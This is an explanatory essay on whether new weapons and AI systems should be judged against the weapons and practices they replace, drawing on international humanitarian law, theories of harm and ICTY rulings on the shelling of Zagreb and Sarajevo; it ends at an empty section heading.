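# Should AI harms be judged against the weapons and practices they replace?

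## The question and the terms it uses

People who defend a new weapon or artificial intelligence (AI) system often concede that it will do harm, but argue that it will do no more than the weapons, soldiers or software already in use. Critics reply that some acts and some levels of risk are unacceptable whatever the alternative. This is an old disagreement in the law of war, and people who must decide whether an AI system is safe enough to use now face it too.

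*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) describes a case that illustrates the question. An enemy command centre stands in a city. Most of the people in it are soldiers, but five to ten civilians, including cleaners and secretaries, usually work there too. The attacker could drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that finds its own targets by recognising uniforms and weapons. The attacker knows that the drone will probably misidentify three to five of the civilians as fighters and shoot them.

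Wood, who studies the ethics of military technology, thinks the comparison settles the matter. Wood argues that if the law allows the bomb, it must also allow the drone, which kills fewer of the same civilians, and that dropping the bomb would be illegal when the drone is available. This is a comparative argument, the claim that a system is acceptable because it does no more harm than its baseline. The baseline is what the system is compared with, here the bomb. Wood's version requires the bomb to be lawful in the first place, so doing less harm than a massacre would not make a drone acceptable.

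The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war, gives the opposite answer in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. It holds that before switching on an autonomous weapon, a commander must make sure that every strike it might carry out will be lawful. A drone known to shoot secretaries would probably fail that test. The ICRC also wants a treaty banning any autonomous weapon designed or used to target people directly. This would be an absolute prohibition, a rule that forbids an act or weapon whatever the alternatives would do, so the harm the bomb would cause would be irrelevant. On 25 August 2026, the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC renewed their joint call for new rules. According to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International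 Rules* (2026), a news report, they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", though they did not ask for a ban on every autonomous weapon.

The answer determines whether a system that harms people can still count as an improvement. If Wood is right, a commander who expects the drone to kill four civilians may have a duty to send it, and an engineer who reduces the four to three has made war a little better. If the ICRC is right, the drone stays forbidden, even though the bomb may kill some civilians who would have survived the drone. The comparative answer also has a drawback, because it ties the limit on harm to the harm people already tolerate. A system could then do great harm and still be acceptable if the status quo is bad enough, unless a fixed rule also governs the baseline.

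### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war fight it. Whether they had a right to go to war is a separate question, and IHL protects people on both sides regardless of who started the fighting. Under IHL, a commander may lawfully launch an attack knowing that it will kill civilians, if the attack meets certain conditions. Most of the conditions relevant here are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949.

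Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. Article 41 also protects soldiers who surrender or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves.

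Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The same article contains the rule of proportionality, which bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

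Article 57 requires precautions in attack. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Proportionality requires a commander to weigh the civilian harm from an attack against the military gain from that same attack, not to judge whether one weapon is worse than another, as the name might suggest. Of the four rules, only precautions plainly obliges a commander to compare weapons, and the last paragraph of Article 57 rules out reading that rule as authorising attacks on civilians. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would break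 the law in some or all circumstances; older weapons are not part of that test.

Wood and the ICRC also disagree about what counts as an attack, which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". Wood argues that a machine cannot act, so the only attack in the drone case is the human decision to send the drone against a command centre, which is a military objective. What follows is the execution of a process, much like the flight of an artillery shell. The ICRC acknowledges that views diverge, but it treats each instance in which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. The secretary's death is therefore either incidental harm within a lawful attack or the result of a separate attack for which somebody must answer. The wording of Article 49 does not obviously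 favour either reading, and much of the legal dispute over the drone is about which one is correct.

### Whom the rules bind

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. In July 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry for Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions showed 175 parties, including Russia, Ukraine, China, France and the United Kingdom. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the protocol in December 1977 but have never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey do not appear in the entry.

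Some parties joined with declarations about how they read the text, and a few of these affect any comparison between weapons. Australia takes "military advantage" to mean the advantage expected from an attack as a whole, not only from isolated parts of it, which gives a commander more to weigh against civilian deaths. Algeria reads "feasible" precautions as those that are possible given the circumstances and the information and means available at the time. On that reading, a commander who has no drone does not break the rule by failing to use one.

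The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* also covers only international armed conflicts, which Article 1 defines to include the struggles of peoples against colonial domination, alien occupation and racist régimes. It does not cover ordinary civil wars. This is a large gap, since most present-day conflicts are civil wars and treaty law contains fairly few rules on how the parties may fight them.

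Customary international law consists of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and a state need not formally accept a customary rule to be bound by it. To identify the customary rules of war, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) spent eight years on research that included experts' reports on state practice in nearly 50 countries. According to *Customary international humanitarian law*, the ICRC found 161 rules, of which 159 apply in international conflicts and 148 in non-international ones. Many of the rules for non-international conflicts bind armed groups as well as states.

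All four duties described above are among them. *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* (Henckaerts, 2005) lists distinction as Rules 1 and 7, the ban on indiscriminate attacks as Rules 11 and 12, proportionality as Rule 14 and the main precautions as Rules 15 to 17, all applying in both kinds of conflict. If that is correct, an American or Israeli commander owes civilians much the same core duties as a British one, whatever treaties their governments have ratified. However, the list is the ICRC's account of what states do and accept. No state has signed it, and the ICRC declines to call the study the final word on custom.

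In cases that no treaty covers, Article 1 of the Protocol keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers call this the Martens Clause. It matters for new technology because existing IHL does not mention any autonomous weapons by name except mines, and the clause makes it difficult to argue that the treaties allow whatever they do not mention.

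### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, pointed out that states had not agreed on a definition, and the wording is still disputed. But the definition used in their paper is very close to the ICRC's, and Wood finds variants of it in documents from the US Department of Defense and from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban.

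In outline, the makers or users of such a weapon load it with a target profile, a general description that a sensor can match, such as the shape of a type of vehicle, its heat or radar signature, and its speed and direction. A person then activates the weapon. After that, its surroundings trigger it, and it applies force when its sensors detect something that fits the profile. The person who activated it therefore may not know what it will hit, or exactly where and when. This doesn't require AI, because a crude sensor and a simple rule are enough.

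The definition therefore covers much old equipment. Most of the world's navies mount close-in defence guns that detect incoming missiles and shoot them down so quickly that a sailor has little time to approve each burst. Anti-radiation missiles home in on signals from radar stations. Loitering munitions circle over an area until a target appears, and many, though not all, choose the target without human help. The ICRC also includes the active protection systems that guard vehicles against incoming projectiles, and mines, which it describes as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and software that only advises a human decision-maker.

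Wood uses this breadth to argue that anyone who holds that autonomous weapons as such cannot respect distinction has to explain what is unlawful about a gun that has defended ships against missiles for decades. This seems right as a reply to the blanket claim, but it gives much less support to the drone in the command centre. Militaries today mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians or barriers keep them out, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. An object flying at a ship at missile speed is very unlikely to be innocent, whereas a person in an office holding something long and thin may well be. The weapons err even against equipment. Wood concedes that an anti-radiation missile may home in on a civilian radar, and that some anti-tank weapons could mistake a digger for a tank.

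The ICRC accepts the broad definition and distinguishes between the weapons it covers. Its proposed treaty would prohibit weapons whose behaviour nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, as well as those aimed at people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and situation of use. Such a treaty would allow the naval gun within those restrictions but prohibit the drone.

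### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Risk here means expected harm, that is, how bad an outcome would be, weighted by how likely it is. The absolute risk of a system is the total risk it poses, with no baseline subtracted. The marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the new system − risk under the baseline

Suppose that eight civilians are working in the command centre and that the drone will shoot four of them. The absolute figure is four deaths. Measured against the bomb, which would kill all eight, the marginal figure is minus four, and the drone appears to save four lives. Measured against calling off the attack, it is plus four. The marginal figure changes with the baseline, even though the drone kills the same people. In Wood's example, the bomb is the natural baseline because the command centre is valuable enough to justify either weapon and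 the attacker has only those two. Real choices are seldom so limited, and someone has to judge what would have happened otherwise.

AI developers face much the same choice as the commander. A company may find that its new model would give some help to a person trying to make a pathogen or break into a power grid. It could estimate the total risk from that help and withhold the model if the risk is above a certain level. Or it could estimate only what the model adds to the help that person can already get from a search engine, a textbook or a competitor's product, and release the model if the addition is small. The developer has to decide which estimate counts when it writes its safety framework, the document that sets out the risks it will and will not accept.

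The developer's problem is harder in one way. The commander is considering a particular building and a particular bomb, but the developer has to choose a baseline for the whole world. That could be the tools people had before modern AI or the tools they have today, including the riskiest models other companies already sell. The choice matters because a model that looks dangerous compared with the technology of 2023 may look harmless compared with one released last month.

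## How the argument from existing weapons works

The commander in the city and the AI developer can both defend their choice with the same argument. Applied to weapons, it has five premises:

1. Using the old weapon in this situation is permissible.
2. The attacker will use the new weapon instead of the old one, not in addition to it.
3. Each use of the new weapon does no more harm than a use of the old one, counting the same kinds of harm for both.
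4. The attacker will not use the new weapon more often than the old one.
5. Using the new weapon involves no wrong of a kind that using the old one did not.

If all five are true, it is hard to see how anyone could allow the old weapon and forbid the new one.

People also use the comparison to argue that the new weapon is better, or that using it is obligatory. These conclusions need different premises. A weapon is better if it does less harm in total, even if the baseline was a massacre and neither is permissible. For its use to be obligatory, it must also be available and do the same military job. Wood calls the use of such a weapon "obligatory", but the commander may still call off the attack. The commander therefore has a duty not to bomb when a drone would do the same job, but no duty to send a drone that will shoot secretaries.

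A looser version of the argument is that critics who accept artillery cannot consistently object to autonomous weapons. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, similarly argues that almost every objection to these weapons applies equally to self-driving cars, which most people welcome. Either could malfunction or be hacked, and driving through a city seems about as hard for software as telling a soldier from a civilian. Dombrovszki responds similarly to the worry that autonomous weapons will make war more likely. Gunpowder, steam and nuclear weapons also gave some armies a sudden advantage, so critics should either oppose all new military technology or drop the objection.

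A critic can consistently condemn both artillery and drones, and the argument gives that critic no reason to approve of either. It is also consistent to tolerate an old evil and ban a new one. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, point out that a ban on LSD is fairly easy to enforce because few people sell or use it, whereas a ban on alcohol would have to be enforced against tens of millions of drinkers. A government could therefore ban LSD and allow alcohol even if it thought alcohol did more harm. For the same reason, it may be consistent to ban a drone that few armies have bought and allow a more harmful gun that every army owns.

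### Permissible baselines, comparable harms and new wrongs

Wood assumes that the bomb is permissible. The command centre is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths, more than either weapon is expected to cause. If it justified only two, both weapons would exceed the limit, and the drone's advantage over the bomb would not make it lawful. Likewise, if the baseline is a weapon that treaties have since banned, improving on it does not make the new weapon lawful.

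The comparison must also count each kind of harm on both sides. As Caulkins and colleagues explain, heroin kills many people by overdose but does little damage to the organs even in chronic users, while tobacco kills few by overdose and hundreds of thousands through cancer and heart disease. Which drug is worse depends on how much weight one gives each kind of harm, which is a value judgement. They recommend a table with a column for each kind of harm instead of a single score. In Wood's example of a bomb and a drone, one column would show deaths in the command centre and another the risk to a few dozen people in the office building next door, which the bomb might damage. The drone does better in both. A choice between a bomb that kills eight people and a weapon that kills four and permanently disables ten would be much harder, because it requires weighing deaths against disabilities.

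Wood's case is also easy because the drone shoots only people the bomb would have killed, so replacing the bomb with the drone leaves no civilian worse off. Most improvements harm some people who would otherwise have been safe. If self-driving cars halved road deaths, some of the people they killed would have survived with human drivers.

Critics of the drone are most likely to disagree with the premise about new kinds of wrong. The bomb kills a secretary who happens to be near soldiers, whereas the drone picks the secretary out and shoots. To many people this looks like a direct attack on a civilian, which the law forbids however few civilians die. Wood replies that if the fault is using a weapon that can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers, the bomb is worse, because it can't tell them apart at all. The commander's intention is also the same in both cases. This is a good answer to those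 who think the drone is too inaccurate, but it doesn't fully answer the original complaint. A bomb selects nobody inside the building, and someone can object to a machine selecting people as targets without believing that bombs are better at sparing civilians. Whether some acts are wrong however they compare with the alternatives is a separate question, which belongs to the case for absolute prohibitions.

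### Harm per strike and total harm

Suppose an old weapon kills 4 civilians per strike, and an army makes 100 strikes with it, killing 400. A new weapon kills only 2 per strike, but because it is cheap and puts no pilot at risk, the army makes 300 strikes. Those strikes kill 600 civilians, 200 more than before, even though each one kills half as many.

Total harm is the harm per strike multiplied by the number of strikes. If the army retires the old weapon altogether, total harm falls only if:

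new harm per strike × new strikes < old harm per strike × old strikes

Dividing both sides by the new harm per strike and by the number of old strikes gives the break-even condition:

new strikes ÷ old strikes < old harm per strike ÷ new harm per strike

Total harm falls only if the number of strikes grows by a smaller factor than the ratio of old to new harm per strike. Here the ratio is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so the army does as much harm as before at 200 strikes and more beyond that.

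The army might also keep the old weapon and use both. This is a matter of displacement, the extent to which the new weapon is a substitute for the old one. Each new strike adds 2 deaths, and each old strike that it replaces removes 4. Total harm then falls only if:

old strikes replaced ÷ new strikes > new harm per strike ÷ old harm per strike

More than half of the new strikes must therefore replace old ones. The table shows how widely total harm can vary while the harm per strike stays the same.

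| What the army does | Old strikes | New strikes | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the old weapon | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Replaces every old strike with one new strike | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Retires the old weapon and doubles its strikes | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Retires the old weapon and triples its strikes | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| Makes 100 new strikes, 40 of which replace old ones | 60 | 100 | 440 |
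| Makes 100 new strikes, none of which replace old ones | 100 | 100 | 600 |

Drug and tobacco researchers have used this kind of calculation for years. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a National Academies Press chapter on tobacco policy, calculates total harm by multiplying harm per use by the intensity of use and the number of users. It warns that these quantities affect one another, because people who think a product is safer may be more likely to start using it and less likely to stop.

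Riskier or wider use can cancel out some of a safer product's benefit, but how much varies. A 1975 study found that people drove safer cars so much more dangerously that the benefit was lost, but later research refuted it. People did speed more, but deaths still fell. One estimate is that air bags cut deaths by 13.8% to 26.1%, although deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose. The benefit of snus, a form of oral tobacco, seems very hard to cancel out. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites a modelling study which estimated that 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take up snus to offset the health gain from one smoker who switched to it.

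These examples are an imperfect guide to how armies behave. Drivers who speed risk their own lives, which limits how much more they speed, whereas commanders who order more strikes put other people at risk. Expense and the loss of soldiers are more likely to limit the number of strikes, and a cheap drone reduces both. This is the serious part of the worry that autonomous weapons make war more likely. Dombrovszki's reply that earlier inventions had the same effect does not show that the effect is small, and the objection may be true of all those weapons.

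The argument is therefore stronger for a single attack than for a policy. Wood's commander will attack one building once, so the choice of weapon cannot change the number of attacks. A government deciding whether to buy ten thousand drones has to estimate how often its forces will use them and which of those strikes would have happened anyway. Caulkins and colleagues make a similar point about drugs, writing that users may choose between substances, but "societies choose between policies". The government should compare the future with the drones to the future without them. This comparison can also favour the drones, because if the extra strikes would end the war a year early, the baseline includes the deaths that another year of fighting would have caused.

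### When the victim would have died anyway

The argument also depends on what it means to harm someone. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms people if they would otherwise have been better off. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) gives a more exact version, in which an event is harmful overall for a person if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur, meaning the one most like ours.

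On this account, the drone does not harm the secretary overall, because the bomb would have killed the secretary anyway if the commander had not sent the drone. That conclusion seems odd, since the secretary has just been shot. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. In a well-known example, a man called Knight flies into a rage and chokes a philosopher called Phil. Knight has been to anger management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. If harm depends only on what would have happened otherwise, the choking benefited Phil. The philosopher Ben Bradley objects that people could then turn their cruelties into benefits by becoming the sort of person who would have done something worse. An army could improve its record in the same way, by having a more brutal plan ready.

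Hanna answers that when someone acts freely, we should ask how the victim would have fared if that person had not performed that type of act at all. The type depends on the person's most basic intention. Knight's was to hurt Phil, so the right comparison is with leaving Phil unhurt. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, proposes a simpler test, that you harm people if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. Both tests give the right answer about Phil. They also imply that the drone harms the secretary, because the commander's basic intention is to attack the command centre and the secretary would be alive if there had been no attack.

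Wood can accept this. Immerman stresses that harm and obligation are independent, and gives the example of a parent who rightly harms a dog by throwing a rock at it because that is the only way to stop it attacking a toddler. The drone strike may likewise be justified even though it harms the secretary, but the justification has to come from the military value of the command centre, not from the existence of a worse weapon. The comparison with the bomb provides evidence of that justification, because if destroying the command centre justifies killing eight civilians, it also justifies killing four.

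The problem is harder when somebody else would have killed the victim anyway. Suppose one gunman shoots a man a moment before another gunman would have. The man would have died without the first shot, so even on Immerman's test the first gunman seems not to have harmed him overall. Hanna accepts that verdict but adds that the shot is still harmful in one respect, suggesting that an event can be harmful in this way because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive someone of future life. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* has a milder example of the distinction between overall harm and harm in one respect. A footballer who twists an ankle while scoring an important goal may be better off overall, but the twisted ankle is still a harm.

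Nobody would excuse the first gunman because a second was waiting to kill the same victim. If the first gunman's act was not harmful overall, its wrongness must come from something else, such as the victim's right not to be killed. Hanna allows for this, saying that we may need a theory of rights as well as a theory of harm to judge how much a harm matters. So even if we could prove that a weapon leaves nobody worse off, using it might still wrong someone.

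Other philosophers, prominently Seana Shiffrin, defend non-comparative accounts of harm. On these accounts, to harm people is to put them in a condition that is bad in itself, such as pain, injury or death, whatever would otherwise have happened. This avoids the preemption problem. The comparative argument still works, because its defender can count the people harmed and prefer four to eight, but can no longer claim that the four suffered no harm.

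### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover examines the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway. He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa argued similarly. Glover points out that the excuse would cover almost anything, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. Yet the excuse is hard to refute if one judges acts by their consequences.

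Glover distinguishes this argument from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter, which is easier to answer. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. By their next raid they have developed scruples, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, here a hundredth, and calls this the principle of divisibility. Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) calculate that each bandit's share is still a hundred beans, or one lunch. Under this principle, a company that makes one small part of a weapon could not escape blame by saying that its contribution was small.

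This doesn't settle the scientist's case, because refusing the job would not reduce the harm at all. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't help either. An accurate description of what the scientist does includes the equally qualified replacement who is waiting, and if everyone in that position took the job, the result would be no worse than if they all refused.

Glover's main reply is that the excuse is often false once one counts the side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work. The refusal may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the research without seeming a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. An arms race could work the same way if each state that adopts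 a weapon makes its neighbours less willing to do without it.

Sometimes the side effects are too weak to matter, as they may be when the scientist is obscure and has a large family and no other prospect of work. Glover thinks we should then accept the excuse. He prefers this to a list of absolute prohibitions, which would be very long and which nobody has explained how to draw up. He also rejects the principle, taken from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world, but not through me.

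Bernard Williams had defended something close to that principle. In his example, soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives offer to free the rest if a visitor shoots one. Williams denies that accepting is obviously right, because what people cannot bring themselves to do is part of who they are, but he does not say that the visitor should refuse. Glover replies that by refusing, the visitor would sacrifice nineteen other people for the sake of personal integrity.

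A different objection, in Pomona College's notes, is that failing to do one's part may be unfair even if it burdens no one. Glover excuses people who don't vote when their party is certain to win, because they don't make voting harder for anyone else, whereas someone who stops helping to push a car leaves more work for the others. Forcehimes and Semrau (2015), in *The Difference We Make*, see cases like the voting one as a problem for moral theory. If people could limit climate change together but each would achieve nothing alone, a theory based only on the consequences of each person's acts may not require any of them to start.

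Even if one sides with Glover, the excuse depends on facts that are hard to establish. The scientist has to know that the replacement would be as capable and would start as soon. States that say an enemy will build the weapon anyway, and companies that say a competitor will build the AI model anyway, are predicting what a rival would do if they held back, and they have an interest in concluding that the rival would go ahead.

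### Three baselines in one case

Suppose an army regularly attacks command centres in a city. Last year it used artillery, which killed ten civilians a month. This year it uses drones, which kill six. If it had not bought drones, it would have bought guided bombs, which would also have killed six. But the army could have done the same damage at night, when the cleaners and secretaries had gone home, and killed only one. Let us assume it should have attacked at night.

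The army can choose the verdict on the drones by choosing the baseline. With the drones, there are four fewer deaths a month than there used to be, the same number as there would have been without them, and five more than there should have been.

The past is usually the easiest baseline to measure, but it can mislead. Immerman describes a patient who keeps getting worse after treatment, but more slowly than they would have without it. A before-and-after comparison counts the treatment as a harm. Similarly, if deaths in the city fell because many residents fled, the comparison would credit the drones. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a more careful version, in which an event harms people if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. Under this version, the treatment doesn't harm the patient, because the disease causes the decline. The strike does harm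 each of the six civilians, who were alive before it and are dead after it. But this version doesn't settle whether the army should prefer drones to bombs.

Comparing what happened with what would have happened without the drones is a better way to judge the effect of buying them, because it leaves out changes they did not cause. But as in the case of Knight, this comparison can make bad conduct look harmless when the alternative was also bad. The bombs were no better than the drones, so the drones seem to do no additional harm, even though the army could have spared five people a month with either weapon.

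What ought to have happened is a poor baseline for defining harm because, as Immerman's dog example illustrates, people sometimes ought to do harm. It is much more useful for testing whether an act is permissible. The comparative argument needs a baseline that is itself permissible. If the army ought to have attacked at night, bombing by day was not permissible, so comparing the drones with the bombs does not show that using the drones is permissible. The disadvantage is that someone has to know what the army ought to have done before making the comparison. For weapons, much of that knowledge has to come from the law.

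## Indiscriminate attacks in treaty law and in court

Wood's bomb can serve as a lawful baseline only if its use complies with the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I defines these attacks in three sub-paragraphs. An attack that fits any one of them is unlawful, even if every other weapon the attacker owned would have killed more people.

### The three definitions

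The fault in sub-paragraph (a) is in how the attack is aimed, so a soldier can commit it with any weapon, even a very accurate one. Gunners commit it if they shell a town without aiming at a particular barracks or battery. So does a pilot who drops leftover bombs on a city on the way home.

Under sub-paragraph (b), an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a "method or means of combat" that "cannot be directed" at a particular military objective. In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC explains that "means" generally refers to weapons and "methods" to how people use them. Its example of a weapon that cannot be aimed precisely enough is the V-2, the long-range rocket that Germany fired at London and Antwerp in 1944 and 1945. Even a crew that wanted to hit a ministry could not aim the rocket at anything much smaller than a city.

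Sub-paragraph (c) concerns effects that the attacker cannot limit. A weapon with such effects may land exactly where the attacker wants and still do harm far beyond that point. The commentary gives germs and the poisoning of drinking water as examples. Fire and floodwater are less clear cases, because an attacker may be able to contain them in some places but not in others.

In each case, the attack must also be of a kind that strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction. Firing an inaccurate rocket at tanks in an empty desert would probably not break the rule, because there are no civilians to hit.

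None of these definitions refers to what another weapon would have done. If they did, Germany might have had a legal defence for using the V-2. The Butt Report, a British review of August 1941, found that only about one in three of the bomber crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. By that standard, a rocket that missed by several miles was not unusual. The ICRC nevertheless treats the V-2 as the standard example of a weapon that falls under (b).

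But sub-paragraph (b) contains no figure for how accurate a weapon must be. Every weapon misses sometimes, so a judge deciding whether a gun "cannot be directed" at a building needs some idea of how much error is too much. Existing weapons are an obvious place to look for a standard.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

A soldier who fires a rifle into a crowd uses a lawful weapon unlawfully. Lawyers call a weapon indiscriminate by nature if no amount of care by the attacker can confine it to soldiers, as with a germ that spreads from person to person. An army may keep a lawful weapon that it has misused, but it must give up one that is indiscriminate by nature.

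Lawyers disagree about how bad a weapon has to be to count as indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC requires that soldiers be able to use it lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. In a 1996 dissenting opinion at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), Judge Rosalyn Higgins proposed a test that would rule out fewer weapons, under which a weapon is unlawful in itself if it cannot be targeted at a military objective only. A drone that is reliable against soldiers in trenches but not in offices would pass Higgins's test, but it would fail the ICRC's if its makers expected armies to use it in offices.

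Higgins was writing about nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had asked the ICJ, the UN's principal court, whether international law ever permitted their threat or use. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the court held that states must never use weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets", and that this rule applied to past, present and future weapons.

Some nuclear states replied that a nuclear weapon need not be indiscriminate. The United Kingdom gave the example of a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas, which might kill few civilians. This argument was about how the weapon is used, and it partly succeeded. The court thought nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of war but said it could not be certain that every use would break it. The judges split seven to seven, and the court concluded by the president's casting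 vote that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but that it could not say whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

The court did compare nuclear weapons with others, observing that their heat and blast were vastly more powerful and that radiation was unique to them. These differences helped to explain why nuclear weapons were so hard to use lawfully. The court did not reason that a nuclear weapon might be no worse than the conventional bombing that had already destroyed whole cities. Its reservation about survival helps defenders of the comparative argument more, because it leaves open whether a terrible enough alternative could matter. But the court said only that it could not decide the point.

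### The rockets that hit Zagreb

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court, gave the clearest judicial response to a comparative argument in the case of Milan Martić. Martić was president of the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a breakaway Serb state inside Croatia. On 1 May 1995, Croatian forces attacked part of its territory. According to the ICTY's *Summary of Judgement for Milan Martić* (2007), Martić responded by ordering rocket attacks on Zagreb. On 2 May, rockets struck the city's main square, several shopping streets, a school and the airport, killing five people and injuring at least 160. The next day they hit the national theatre and a children's hospital, killing two more people and injuring 54.

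The weapon was the M-87 Orkan, a launcher for unguided rockets designed mainly for use against soldiers and armoured vehicles. Each rocket that struck Zagreb carried 288 bomblets, and each bomblet contained 420 steel pellets that could kill at a range of ten metres. According to trial extracts in the ICRC's teaching file on the case, *The Prosecutor v. Milan Martic*, the rocket ejected its bomblets 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground, scattering them over about two hectares.

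The Orkan's maximum range was 50 kilometres, and the crews fired from between 47 and 51 kilometres away. An expert witness, Jožef Poje, used the weapon's firing tables to calculate how far the rockets would stray at 49 kilometres. The ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2008), the appeal judgment, gives the result as an ellipse with semi-axes of 972 and 1,032 metres. The area of an ellipse is π times the product of its semi-axes:

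π × 972 m × 1,032 m ≈ 3.2 million m², or about 3.2 square kilometres

A crew aiming at the defence ministry could thus expect the rocket to open somewhere above a three-square-kilometre area of the city, and its bomblets would cover less than one per cent of that area. The Krajina army had reported firing at the defence ministry, the presidential palace and the airport. It hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park.

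The trial judges found that the Orkan was "incapable of hitting specific targets" because of its characteristics and the range at which it was fired. They also called it "an indiscriminate weapon", but did not make clear whether they meant the weapon in general or only this use of it. The appeal judges upheld the finding for "the circumstances of the case", which suggests the second reading. An Orkan fired from much closer at tanks in open country would have a smaller error and fewer civilians to hit. Many states have since joined a treaty that bans cluster munitions at any range.

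On appeal, Martić argued that many armies had recently used similar weapons, which the judges dismissed as irrelevant. He also argued that, apart from the Orkan, the Krajina army had only the Luna, a more powerful rocket. This closely resembles Wood's argument for the drone. The judges rejected it too, saying that the existence of another rocket had no bearing on whether the Orkan was indiscriminate. The prosecution also disputed the comparison, saying that the Luna would have been the more logical choice for hitting specific military targets, but the judges did not need to settle that dispute.

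Wood could accept this result, because Martić never showed that firing a Luna into central Zagreb would have been lawful. The ruling was also limited to whether the Orkan was indiscriminate, so a less harmful alternative may still matter to whether a commander has taken all feasible precautions. The ICRC's teaching file lists these as separate questions for students.

The defence also used the enemy's conduct as a baseline, arguing that the shelling was a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. The tribunal was less consistent on this. When it reviewed the charges in 1996, it held that nothing could justify an attack on civilians, even if the attack was a proportionate response to the same crime. In 2007 the trial judges instead went through the conditions for a lawful reprisal and found that two were not met: peace talks were still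 going on, so the shelling was not a last resort, and nobody had given a formal warning. That approach implies that a reprisal defence might sometimes succeed. The appeal judges were firmer on self-defence, saying that the ban on attacking civilians "is absolute", which leaves no obvious room for the ICJ's reservation about a state's survival.

The tribunal also held that judges may infer a direct attack on civilians from the use of an indiscriminate weapon. Martić claimed he lacked the military knowledge to foresee the Orkan's effects. The judges cited his earlier statements about attacking Zagreb and added that nobody involved could have doubted those effects after the first day's news coverage. He received a 35-year sentence for the shelling and many other crimes.

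In December 2007, the ICTY reached a similar conclusion about a cruder weapon. Dragomir Milošević commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. Its soldiers attached rocket motors to aircraft bombs and launched them from the ground. The trial judges found that crews could direct these modified air bombs only at a general area, and treated them as indiscriminate. The Orkan, by contrast, had firing tables and was more accurate at some ranges. Ukraine's *Volume XIV of the Annexes to the Memorial* (2018) reproduces passages from both judgments, including the paragraph that infers Martić's intention from the rocket. Ukraine submitted the volume to the ICJ in a case against Russia that partly concerned the financing of terrorism.

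### How accurate artillery normally is

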